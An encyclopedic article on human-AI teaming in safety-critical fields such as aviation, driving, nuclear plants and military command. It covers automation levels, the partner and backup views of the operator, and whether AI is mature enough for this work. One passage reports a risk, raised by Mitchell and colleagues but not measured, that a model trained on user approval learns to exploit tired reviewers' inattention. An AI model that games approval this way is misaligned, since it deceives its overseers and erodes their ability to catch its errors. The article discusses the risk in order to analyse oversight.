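# Human-AI teaming in safety-critical work and the dispute over whether AI is mature enough for it

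## Operators, automation and AI in safety-critical work

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI share a task and each adjusts to what the other does. Pilots, drivers, doctors, nuclear plant staff and military officers now work this way, or close to it, in jobs where a mistake can kill. The operator is the trained person who works with the AI and is accountable for the outcome. This includes a driver who must watch the road while the car steers itself, but not a passenger in a driverless taxi.

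Researchers disagree about the human operator's role and about whether today's AI is mature enough to be the operator's teammate. Both disputes draw on ideas that psychologists and engineers developed for older automated systems, such as autopilots and chemical plants, and not all of those ideas apply fully to AI.

### What makes work safety-critical

Work is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives examples from a dozen sectors. They include aircraft collision avoidance systems, which warn pilots of other aircraft, and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the one ahead. Other examples are radiation therapy machines, emergency shutdown systems for nuclear reactors, and military missile guidance.

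No safety-critical system is perfectly safe. Engineers measure risk by combining how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and they call a system safe once that risk falls below what society will tolerate. The tolerable level is extremely low in some fields, and it varies with the setting. People accept more risk from an aircraft at war, for example, than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers. Any AI added to a commercial cockpit would join a system that is already very safe. The National Academies cite a fatality risk on commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, which means someone who flew every day would wait about 25,000 years on average for a fatal accident.

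In many industries, developers have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That use includes the operating domain, which is the set of conditions, such as place, weather and speed, for which engineers design the system and authorities approve it. Outside those conditions, the argument no longer applies. NASA's technology readiness level (TRL) scale measures maturity separately, in nine steps from basic principles to proven use in real operations.

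### Who decides and who acts

In 2000 the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. An airliner's collision avoidance system does nearly all of the first three, since it detects the other aircraft, works out that the paths conflict and picks "climb" or "descend", but in most aircraft the pilot still carries out the manoeuvre.

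For the last two functions, the most important question is who has the final say. On a warship under missile attack, the machine may only show the incoming track and leave the rest to an officer. It may recommend an interception and wait for approval, announce that it will fire in a few seconds unless the officer vetoes it, or fire alone. (Sheridan and William Verplank had earlier drawn up a finer scale, with ten levels.) If the officer is distracted and does nothing, the ship holds its fire when the machine needs approval, but shoots when the machine is set to fire unless vetoed.

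*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight simulation that shows how finely work can be divided between pilot and computer. Twelve professional pilots flew with three levels of automation in targeting. In the first, they did everything by hand. In the second, the computer located and identified the target, but the pilot controlled the weapon's release. In the third, the computer also released the weapon, with no input from the pilot. The pilots tracked and monitored by hand in all three conditions, so even "full automation" covered only one part of the job.

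Control can also vary over time. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) distinguishes shared control, where person and machine act on the vehicle together, from traded control, where they take turns driving. Traded control requires a handover, in which control passes from the AI to the operator or back.

All these schemes describe what a designer intends, but it is less clear whether they predict what operators then do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the engineer David Kaber, agreed with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real life. It seems safest to treat a level of automation only as a description of how work is meant to be divided between operator and machine.

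### The driving levels

The best-known scale of automation is for driving. SAE International, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards, defines six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most warns, or steps in for a moment, as emergency braking does | Drives |
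| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed together | Supervises constantly and steps in as needed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving within its operating domain | May stop watching, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does all the driving within its operating domain and copes with its own failures | Nothing, within that domain |
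| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Nothing |

The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 the person is driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals", according to SAE's one-page chart (2021). From Level 3 the system is driving, but at Level 3 it still needs a person ready to take over. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) calls this person the "fallback-ready user". If that person fails to respond, a Level 3 car may simply stop in its lane, whereas a Level 4 car must bring itself to a safe state.

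An SAE level applies to whichever feature is running, so one car can pass through several levels in a single trip. The level describes the role a person is supposed to have. In SAE's example, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, even while neglecting that role. This is a sensible way to assign duties, but the level doesn't show whether people perform them.

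Driverless services now operate at Level 4, so the National Academies' 2025 description of the state of the art as Levels 0 to 3 is out of date. By December 2026 a fully driverless service had opened on the Las Vegas Strip and driverless taxi fleets were growing on three continents, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Progress in private cars has been less even. Mercedes-Benz was the first German luxury maker to offer Level 3 but then backed away from it, as the Israeli car site icar reported in *מרצדס מסבירה מדוע ההבטחה לנהיגה אוטונומית הקדימה את זמנה* (2026). The company's new motorway system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but it is still Level 2 because they must always be ready to take over, a condition Ashby (2026) notes in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*.

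### How learned AI differs from earlier automation

Traditional automation in aircraft and power plants follows rules that engineers wrote. They specify what the software must do, programmers write it, and testers check it against the specification. A machine-learning system instead learns its behaviour from data. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a model to reduce its errors on a set of examples, and nobody writes down the rule it uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post.

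The failures of a model trained on examples are hard to predict. The National Academies point out that good results on the training examples don't guarantee good results on new ones, and that nobody can trust a model on inputs its training data did not cover. Coverage is hard to define, because any two camera images differ in a huge number of pixels. Models are also poor at detecting inputs unlike their training data, and engineers cannot simply inspect a model to find the gaps. Some errors make no sense to people. For example, one well-known image classifier labelled a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after a slight change to the image.

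The National Academies report considers a 5 percent error rate excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while current methods for safety-critical software allow failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because misidentifying one photograph is different from the failure of a whole subsystem, and a car has several sensors and many successive images to work with. Still, the gap is enormous, and the National Academies think statistical learning alone essentially cannot close it. They propose designing the surrounding system to stay safe when perception is uncertain, for example by slowing down near an object it cannot identify. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning.

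When conventional software fails, engineers can usually trace the fault to a line of code or a missing requirement, correct it and test again. To correct a learned system, however, they usually add data and retrain it, which can change parameters throughout the model. An update meant to fix one error may therefore change behaviour in cases that had already passed testing. It can also mislead operators, who may have spent months learning where the old version went wrong.

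Learned systems vary widely in the range of tasks they handle. A program that looks for tumours in mammograms has one kind of input and one kind of answer, so testers can collect suitable images and count its mistakes. A general language model, trained on text (and often images) from across the internet, will attempt almost any task a user types in. The National Academies observe that this breadth makes it harder to describe, for safety purposes, the range of conditions the model will meet. Without that description, it is hard to say what a test result covers.

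Telling a general model to do only one job doesn't turn it into a single-task system. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes language and vision models that, when given one task, leave out hazards they would otherwise report. A user who narrows the request may get a tidier answer that omits the warning. An operator who assumes that no warning means no hazard is then worse off than one who looked at the scene unaided.

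### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of how automation affects operators is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with process plants and takes some examples from the flight deck. It starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be the hardest parts of the job, and nobody chose them to suit human abilities. They usually consist of monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

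Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, but automation has removed the practice that maintains it. Bainbridge gives the example of moving a process from one steady level to another. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. Physical skills decay with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring the plant may control it like a novice. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the job requires more skill than usual.

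Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace this. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this.

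Operators still have to monitor an automated system, but Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her deeper objection is that monitoring is "an impossible task" if the computer was installed because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. Nobody can check such a computer's decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear how far to trust that judgement if human judgement was not good enough for the job in the first place.

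Her last irony, which follows from the others, is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training because their operators rarely get to practise. She suggests a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulators where that is impossible, though simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined.

Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own, and it applies more narrowly than her paper's title suggests. She accepts automatic shutdown where stopping a process is simple and cheap. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, as in some reactors, she wants a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant. The ironies matter most in cases between these, such as an aircraft in flight, which cannot simply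 stop and may need a person to intervene quickly. In driving automation, people must monitor the system at Level 2 and take over when needed at Level 3.

Writers on AI have taken up the argument again. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) applies it to office work with generative AI, where the job shifts from producing text to checking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends it to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and cites emerging evidence that users lose skills and trust the agents too much. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, finds that expertise erodes in safety-critical settings too. The comparison with office work needs some care because Bainbridge was pessimistic about people under time pressure, and someone checking a draft can usually take another hour. She thought people were impressive problem solvers when nobody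 was rushing them.

### Trust, handover and being out of the loop

Operators rarely check everything a machine does, so they have to decide how far to rely on it. Their trust is calibrated when it matches the AI's reliability in the current situation, which may be very different at night or in snow than on a clear afternoon. An operator who trusts the AI too little disregards good advice, while one who trusts it too much is prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing when it gives no alert, despite other available evidence.

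An operator is out of the loop after losing track of a situation because a machine was handling it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) includes people whose task is to accept or reject what a computer does, so the term may apply to an officer who approves targets from a list as well as to a dozing driver. The condition does the most harm at a handover, when the operator has to work out what is happening and act immediately. Takeover time is the time from the request to take control, or from the failure if no request comes, to the operator's first effective action.

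## Two views of the operator's role: partner in charge or unreliable backup

People disagree about why operators sometimes take over from a machine too late. Supporters of the partner view think the machine gives no sign of trouble until the last moment, and that better engineering would keep the operator informed. They want engineers to build AI as a partner for an operator who stays in charge, and they expect that pair to be safer than the person or the AI alone. Supporters of the backup view think nobody can stay ready for hours to do a job that a machine is already doing, however good the display. They conclude that operators are too unreliable a safeguard, and that engineers should either automate a task fully within a narrow operating domain or leave it to people.

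### Building AI as a partner

The partner view is much older than current AI. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) started from how people work together and asked what a machine would need to join in. People in a good team agree to cooperate, often without saying so, and warn each other before dropping out. The researchers call this agreement the Basic Compact. Team members can also predict and redirect one another, and they work constantly to maintain "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions they share. During an Army exercise the researchers watched, a brigade commander called a staff member just to make sure they had seen a change on the shared display, because the display couldn't show who had noticed it.

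Their best example of a machine that fails at this is an autopilot in icing conditions. Ice can leave one wing with less lift than the other. The autopilot corrects for the difference without alerting the crew, who may notice only when it nears the limit of what it can correct. They then take over late and unprepared, and the aircraft may lurch as control passes to them. A human copilot who had to push harder and harder on the controls would presumably say something. Designers usually respond by adding an alarm, but Klein and colleagues point out that an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound either so early that the crew hear it constantly or too late to help.

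The ten challenges are requirements for a machine, based on how good teams work. It should keep to the Basic Compact, which includes signalling when it can no longer do its part. It should model what its partners are trying to do, behave predictably, accept direction, show its status and intentions, and interpret its partners' signals. It should also be able to negotiate goals, plan jointly, help steer attention to what matters, and limit the time and effort that coordination takes for everyone.

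Three of these demands have become the core design requirements of the partner view. An AI should be observable, so that the operator can see what it is doing and what it will do next. It should be directable, so that the operator can change its course smoothly without having to either leave it alone or switch it off. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already named these two requirements in *How to make automated systems team players* and wanted designers to build them in from the beginning. The third requirement is predictability, which conflicts with adaptability, another quality people want from AI. Klein and colleagues warned that the more a machine adapts to its operator, the harder it may be to predict. Each retraining of a learned system can make prediction harder still.

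The researchers had doubts about their own programme. They wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the compact that people make with each other, and they imagined future machines as team members only "in the way a young child or a novice can be". Some requirements on their list look easier to meet now than in 2004. For example, a language model can discuss goals in ordinary English. Predictability looks no easier to achieve, and it probably matters most when there is no time to talk.

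The fullest recent case for partnership is the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on AI in military command. The report argues that AI copes badly with unfamiliar situations, so people will have to handle those, but that people are poor at monitoring automation. It concludes that engineers should design the person and the AI as a team, and that an effective team "raises performance beyond that of either entity".

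In the partner-in-charge view, the operator should have authority over the AI, partly because people are legally and morally accountable for what they do. The other reason is that people work better when they are closely engaged in a task, and on this argument authority helps keep them engaged, provided it comes with real work to do.

The claim that pairs do better comes with conditions. In the committee's judgement, human-AI teams will not outperform people or AI working alone unless the people can

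- understand and predict what the AI does,
- trust it to an appropriate degree,
- make accurate decisions using its output, and
- control it in time.

The third condition is hard to meet. The National Academies cite research in which people overseeing an automated adviser were more likely to make an error if the adviser had made it first. An operator who reviews an AI's recommendation is therefore not an independent check on it, and nobody can estimate the pair's safety by assuming that their errors are independent.

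The National Academies describe a study in which a software agent filled one of three places in a crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could exchange messages in a restricted form of ordinary language, but it didn't anticipate what its human teammates needed to know. They had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. The people gradually adopted the agent's way of working, and coordination eventually broke down across the whole crew. The same research found that a software teammate could demonstrate good coordination and subtly coach the others, so the harm came from how this agent behaved and not simply from having a machine in the crew.

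The committee did not think suitable AI teammates existed yet. It set out 57 research objectives, some of them 10 to 15 years away, and called them "fundamental prerequisites to the safe introduction of AI into critical operations". It also expected AI to remain inadequate in most novel situations "for the foreseeable future". Much of the argument for keeping an operator depends on that judgement, which was about the AI of 2021 and 2022. If AI came to handle unfamiliar situations better than trained people do, the practical case for human authority would be much weaker, though the moral case would remain.

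### Teammate or tool

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants the operator in charge but dislikes the word "teammate". In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he prefers "tele-bot" for a device under human control and "supertool" for one that extends human abilities. His main objection is that computers are "neither legally nor morally" responsible, so a person who treats one as a colleague may expect it to share responsibility, which it cannot do. He notes that the US Air Force renamed its drones from unmanned autonomous vehicles to remotely piloted vehicles to make clear that a person is responsible for what they do.

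Shneiderman also thinks the teammate metaphor leads to worse designs. One team building a rescue robot had it describe its camera images to the operators in text messages, as a human colleague might over the radio, although a photograph would have given them more detail faster. He quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who concluded that "robots fail as teammates" because people expect them to fill a human role and react badly when they can't. Shneiderman is not against automation, and he praises the Mars rovers for combining extensive automation with extensive human control.

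The National Academies committee considered Shneiderman's argument and kept the word "team". It defines a team as a group whose members depend on each other to reach a common goal, and they need not be equal or even human. Soldiers already work with dogs without putting them in command or expecting them to search a collapsed building the way a person would. A rifle or a map is not a teammate, because it carries out no part of the task with any independence. The committee agrees with Shneiderman that giving AI human-like features is misleading, but it keeps the metaphor in order to draw on research about teams, such as how members back each other up and pass on information before anyone asks.

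Much of this dispute is about vocabulary. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), in its *Book Review*, Shneiderman wants automation to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, which are nearly the same as the partner view's three requirements. The remaining disagreement is over how much the machine should understand about the person. Klein and colleagues want it to model its partners' intentions and notice when they are struggling, whereas Shneiderman's three properties concern only what the person can understand and do. The drone crew's experience gives Klein's side some support, because the agent's failure to anticipate slowed everyone down. But a machine that predicts its operator's needs can be wrong, and a plain display of the same information might have worked as well.

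### The supervisor in name only

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, came to see the driver as an unreliable backup after early tests. Employees rode in cars that drove themselves on motorways and were told to watch the road and be ready to take over, but they did not keep watching. Google decided that it could not rely on handing control back to an inattentive driver, and instead set out to build a car that needs no help from anyone inside it.

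This is telling because the company gave up a product it could have sold much sooner. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because the testers were Google's own staff and an informal trial cannot show whether a stricter system for monitoring drivers would have kept them attentive. The solution also suits cars better than aircraft, since cars can usually pull over.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that governments have made human oversight central to their rules without examining whether "people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". If they aren't, the rule may do harm, because officials who would hesitate to let an algorithm decide by itself may adopt it once a person has to sign off each decision, even if that person rarely catches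 its mistakes. In an opinion article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green extends the criticism to "meaningful" human involvement, a term policymakers often use to distinguish real review from rubber-stamping.

Green's examples come mostly from offices. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) describes people reviewing bans on Gmail accounts with many cases and little time. A pilot has far more training than these reviewers and a personal interest in landing safely. Still, a doctor with a long queue of scans or an officer with a long list of proposed targets is in much the same position as the account reviewer, and a failed review would do more harm.

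Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident in a highly automated system, the nearest operator can take the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much water was left, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps.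 Over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage passed over people with more control than the operators had, such as the designers of the control room and the managers who had let problems with the pipe continue for weeks.

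Both sides can cite the Three Mile Island accident as evidence. A local journalist later remarked that if the operators had left the pumps alone, "the plant would have saved itself", which supports keeping people away from the controls. A supporter of partnership would answer that the operators acted sensibly on false information and that the missing indicator was a failure of observability. The accident can't show which remedy would have worked better, because the operators were badly informed and could also override a safety system that was working.

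Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, and when Elish wrote, that driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter. The case is a problem for the view that AI is only a tool, because on that view the operator looks fully responsible, even if people do the operator's job badly. Shneiderman would reply that manufacturers are liable too, but in practice the operator is the easiest person to find.

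Elish's argument is about blame and doesn't establish that accidents would be rarer without operators. Courts could assign responsibility more fairly without changing the operator's job. But her cases suggest that the presence of a supervisor is poor evidence that supervision works, since an organisation may benefit from having a supervisor even if the supervision doesn't work.

### When better AI makes a worse supervisor

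Supporters of the backup view can also argue that progress in AI will not solve the problem. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that as AI takes over more of the thinking, reviewers have less first-hand command of the work and are less able to spot errors. It cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65 percent. The strongest version of GPT-4 tested in late 2023 scored 39 percent, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94 percent. Although answering exam questions is very different from running a reactor, a reviewer who gets a third of the answers wrong is badly placed to correct a system that misses one in seventeen, unless the two tend to fail on different questions.

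In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they expect operators to lose skills they no longer practise. They add that the AI itself could get worse, because developers often train models on signals such as user approval. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and training counts that approval as success, the next version of the model may produce smoother summaries that are easier to skim and encourage even quicker approval. Training would then reward the model for exploiting the user's inattention. The researchers present this loop as a risk and have not measured it in a working system.

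The remedy Mitchell and her colleagues propose fits the partner view, since they want to keep human overseers and support them much better. Users might have to record a decision before seeing the AI's, or do the task without AI at regular intervals. Employers could plant known errors in the AI's output and give reviewers who miss one a break or retraining. Mitchell and her colleagues also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary. They concede that users may dislike anything that slows them down, and that tracking reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

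They write about AI agents in general, and some of their evidence comes from programmers' reports of boredom and lapses in attention. Aviation requires simulator training and limits working hours, so its operators may be less prone to these problems. But those protections are expensive, and few other workplaces have them.

None of these critics takes the whole backup position. Green and Elish explain why a nominal supervisor gives false assurance, but that doesn't commit them to removing people. Google did conclude that people should be removed, for one kind of vehicle. One can accept the criticism of supervisors and still doubt that full automation is safe.

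### Predictions that evidence can test

The two camps have mostly argued in general terms rather than predicting specific results, but their arguments imply different findings on trust, handover and joint performance.

| | If the partner view is right | If the backup view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Operators who can see and predict what the AI does learn when to rely on it | Operators trust the AI more as it improves, and miss its rare failures even with good displays |
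| Handover | Early warnings and continued involvement let operators take over in time | Some operators always respond too late, so the system must be able to reach a safe state by itself |
| Joint performance | The pair does better than the operator alone and the AI alone | Within a narrow operating domain, the pair does no better than the AI alone, and sometimes worse |

The last row is the most demanding test and is easy to get wrong. Suppose doctors find 80 percent of tumours unaided and 88 percent with an AI's help, while the AI finds 92 percent by itself with no more false alarms. The AI helps the doctors, but their involvement makes the result worse than the AI's alone. To distinguish this from a successful partnership, a study has to measure the doctors alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

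Each side also has a way to explain away bad results. Whenever a human-AI pair fails, a supporter of partnership can blame the design. To test that view fairly, researchers should use a system that meets the three requirements, and they should run it over long shifts with rare failures, where supporters of the backup view expect trouble. A supporter of full automation can say after any crash that the operating domain was too wide. Crash rates for driverless cars are therefore useful only if they include the times when a car failed to detect that it had left its domain.

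The right view may well depend on the job. Partnership has better prospects when the operator has minutes to think and real work to do in the meantime. The view of the operator as an unreliable backup looks stronger when the operator has only seconds to respond and nothing to do until the alarm, at least if the machine can stop safely.

By 2023, researchers had little direct evidence on any of this. In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) looked for studies that had tested a specific AI system with its intended users. Their first search returned 481 papers, of which 13 qualified. For a later version of the review, they widened the search to 640 papers and found 24. These studies had an average of 27 users each, and the smallest had four. About 71 percent were in healthcare, so few covered aviation, nuclear power or the military.

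The systems were mostly immature as well. Bach and colleagues assigned the technology readiness levels themselves because none of the papers had. They put no system at level 9, the top of the scale, and only four at level 8, including a calculator for blood transfusions and a social robot that led exercise sessions for older patients. The studies most often measured users' opinions, such as how much they said they trusted the AI, and a questionnaire can't measure whether someone would take over in time.

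The count understates what researchers knew, because the search terms required a paper to mention AI, which would have left out much of the older work on autopilots and driver assistance. Researchers learned a good deal from that work about how people supervise machines, but less about how they cope with a machine that learned its behaviour from data. In 16 of the 24 studies, the AI gave advice and a person made the decision. Only four tested AI that shared control with its user, the arrangement the two camps disagree about most.

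## The dispute over whether AI is mature enough

One argument for keeping an operator in charge is that AI copes badly with new situations. Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, has made this argument for years. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she recalled that during her three years flying F-18s, an average of one person a month died, always because of problems between pilot and machine.

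*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) argues that machine learning lacks a kind of reasoning that safety-critical work needs, and that companies mistake an impressive demonstration for proof that a product is ready. Progress since 2021 has weakened the claim about reasoning much more than the claim about demonstrations.

### Brittleness and top-down reasoning

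Cummings calls an algorithm brittle if it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Image recognition software may need tens of thousands of pictures to learn what a tiger looks like, and a small change in the scene can still make it fail. It may not recognise a motorcycle lying on its side after a crash. Researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and the software classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Cummings doubts that engineers can fix this by adding more examples, because new conditions keep arising and each new sensor needs its own training data.

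She argues that people need far fewer examples because they reason both bottom-up and top-down. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from the senses, and top-down reasoning uses experience and expectation to fill the gaps. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver sees the visible paint and infers where the rest of the line runs. In her account, machine learning uses only bottom-up reasoning.

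Cummings arranges the reasoning that a task requires on a ladder, which extends an older scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Her examples come from driving:

- **Skill:** keeping the car between the lane lines, which becomes automatic with practice.
- **Rule:** seeing a stop sign and following the procedure for stopping.
- **Knowledge:** seeing part of a sign behind a branch, working out that it is a stop sign, and then applying the rule.
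- **Expertise:** facing several signs that contradict each other and judging what to do when no rule settles it.

Uncertainty grows as tasks move from skills to rules, then knowledge, then expertise, and so does the need for top-down reasoning. Cummings thought machine learning did well at skills if the sensors worked, but could not handle knowledge or expertise. Most driving needs only skills and rules, so a self-driving car can look excellent on a well-marked road on a sunny day.

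Her example of what happens higher up is a crash in Las Vegas in November 2017. A truck driver was slowly backing up to get room for a manoeuvre and expected the vehicle behind him, a driverless shuttle, to back up too. The shuttle's software had no rule for the situation, and the two collided. The case is weaker evidence about reasoning than it looks, because the shuttle also could not drive in reverse. Even if its software had interpreted the truck driver's intentions perfectly, it could have done little more than sound the horn.

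### Technology readiness levels

NASA proposed its scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1970s with seven steps and later extended it to nine. Other US agencies, including the Department of Defense, now use it.

| TRL | What developers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or an application |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function is possible |
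| 4 | Made components work in a laboratory |
| 5 | Made components work in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype of the system in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the environment where it will be used |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it through tests |
| 9 | Proved the actual system in successful operations |

Cummings thinks companies often get the step from TRL 6 to TRL 7 wrong. The "relevant" environment of TRL 6 contains the conditions that engineers consider important. For TRL 7 she relies on a stricter standard from US government auditors, who want to see a technology in its "final form, fit, and function within a realistic environment". For a car, a few sunny suburbs in Arizona might count as relevant, but a realistic environment would include the weather and worn-out roads that customers will encounter.

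By that standard, she put the driverless cars of 2021 at TRL 6. They had performed well in Arizona and California but were still unreliable in rain, in snow, when the sun was low, and on roads with faded lane markings. They were also not in their final form, because manufacturers kept introducing new kinds of lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Each change meant retraining the software that combines the car's sensor data.

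The word "software" doesn't appear in NASA's definitions of the nine technology readiness levels (TRLs), and Cummings uses the Boeing 737 MAX to show why that matters. Versions of the 737 had flown for more than fifty years, so the aircraft looked like a TRL 9. But the MAX had new control software, which she puts at "probably" TRL 5 or 6. Aviation authorities grounded the aircraft after two fatal crashes. In her view, a system is only as mature as its least mature part, and people had assumed the new code was mature because the airframe was old. Her rating is an outsider's estimate made after the event, and the software was conventional code, not a model trained on data. The case is therefore evidence about how organisations judge maturity, and it applies to AI because hospitals and airlines will mostly add new models to equipment they already trust.

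Cummings also warned about cost, but the figure she cited doesn't support her conclusions. She wrote that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, had examined military technologies treated as TRL 7 when they were actually at TRL 6, and that 60 percent of cost growth came after production began. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2017) gives the 60 percent figure, but for all 78 of the Pentagon's major weapon programmes, with no comparison between TRL 6 and TRL 7. The figure is also a share of the overrun, meaning that 60 cents of every extra dollar these programmes cost came after production began. Cummings treated that share as the size of the increase when she asked whether the driverless car industry could withstand "sixty percent or more cost growth".

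The auditors did suggest that the late overruns may mean programmes enter production before anyone has shown that a realistic prototype works, which is close to her point. GAO's 2007 *Defense Acquisitions* provides better evidence for her point. It reported that costs rose 32.3 percent in programmes that began development with immature technologies and 2.6 percent in those that began with mature ones. But ambitious programmes may overrun for other reasons too, and neither report is about safety.

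### The case that AI is ready

One argument on the opposing side is that AI models can now do the reasoning that Cummings said was missing. The best models of 2026 work through unfamiliar problems at expert level, and any of them can explain why a truck might be reversing at a junction and suggest backing up to make room. Scores have also risen on tests that require a model to plan and carry out several steps. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* gives figures from Stanford researchers. Accuracy on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant, rose from about 20 percent to 74.5 percent. Success on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 74.3 percent in early 2026.

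Driverless taxis carry paying passengers. In George Mason University's *From ChatGPT to Tesla's Autopilot* (2023), Cummings was asked when self-driving technology would be ready and answered, "We're not even close." She expected short-distance delivery to come first.

Supporters of faster deployment also compare AI with the people it would replace. Human drivers get tired, drive drunk and look at their phones, so a car needn't be perfect to be an improvement. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in a country once they were widely used. If a regulator spends three more years on tests, about 3,000 people die who could have lived, though nobody can identify them. The argument depends on already having a fair idea of how safe the cars are, because if they turn out to be worse than human drivers, the same delay saves lives.

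The case for deploying automated vehicles now also depends on how else a country could reduce road deaths. In a statement to the US Senate published by Stanford CIS (2026), a centre at Stanford Law School, a speaker from South Carolina notes that driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia. He says that he is ten times more likely to die in a crash than his friends in Britain, and that he can't yet hail a driverless taxi in London. Other countries have cut deaths without this technology, so the United States could do the same while waiting for it. The speaker thinks automated vehicles have "tremendous potential", but fears that treating them as a cure-all makes people overlook their risks.

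Cummings answers the argument from human error in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She says such error has moved from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, where people write the AI's code. A coding mistake can reach every car in the fleet, but so can a correction, whereas advice to human drivers doesn't reach all of them.

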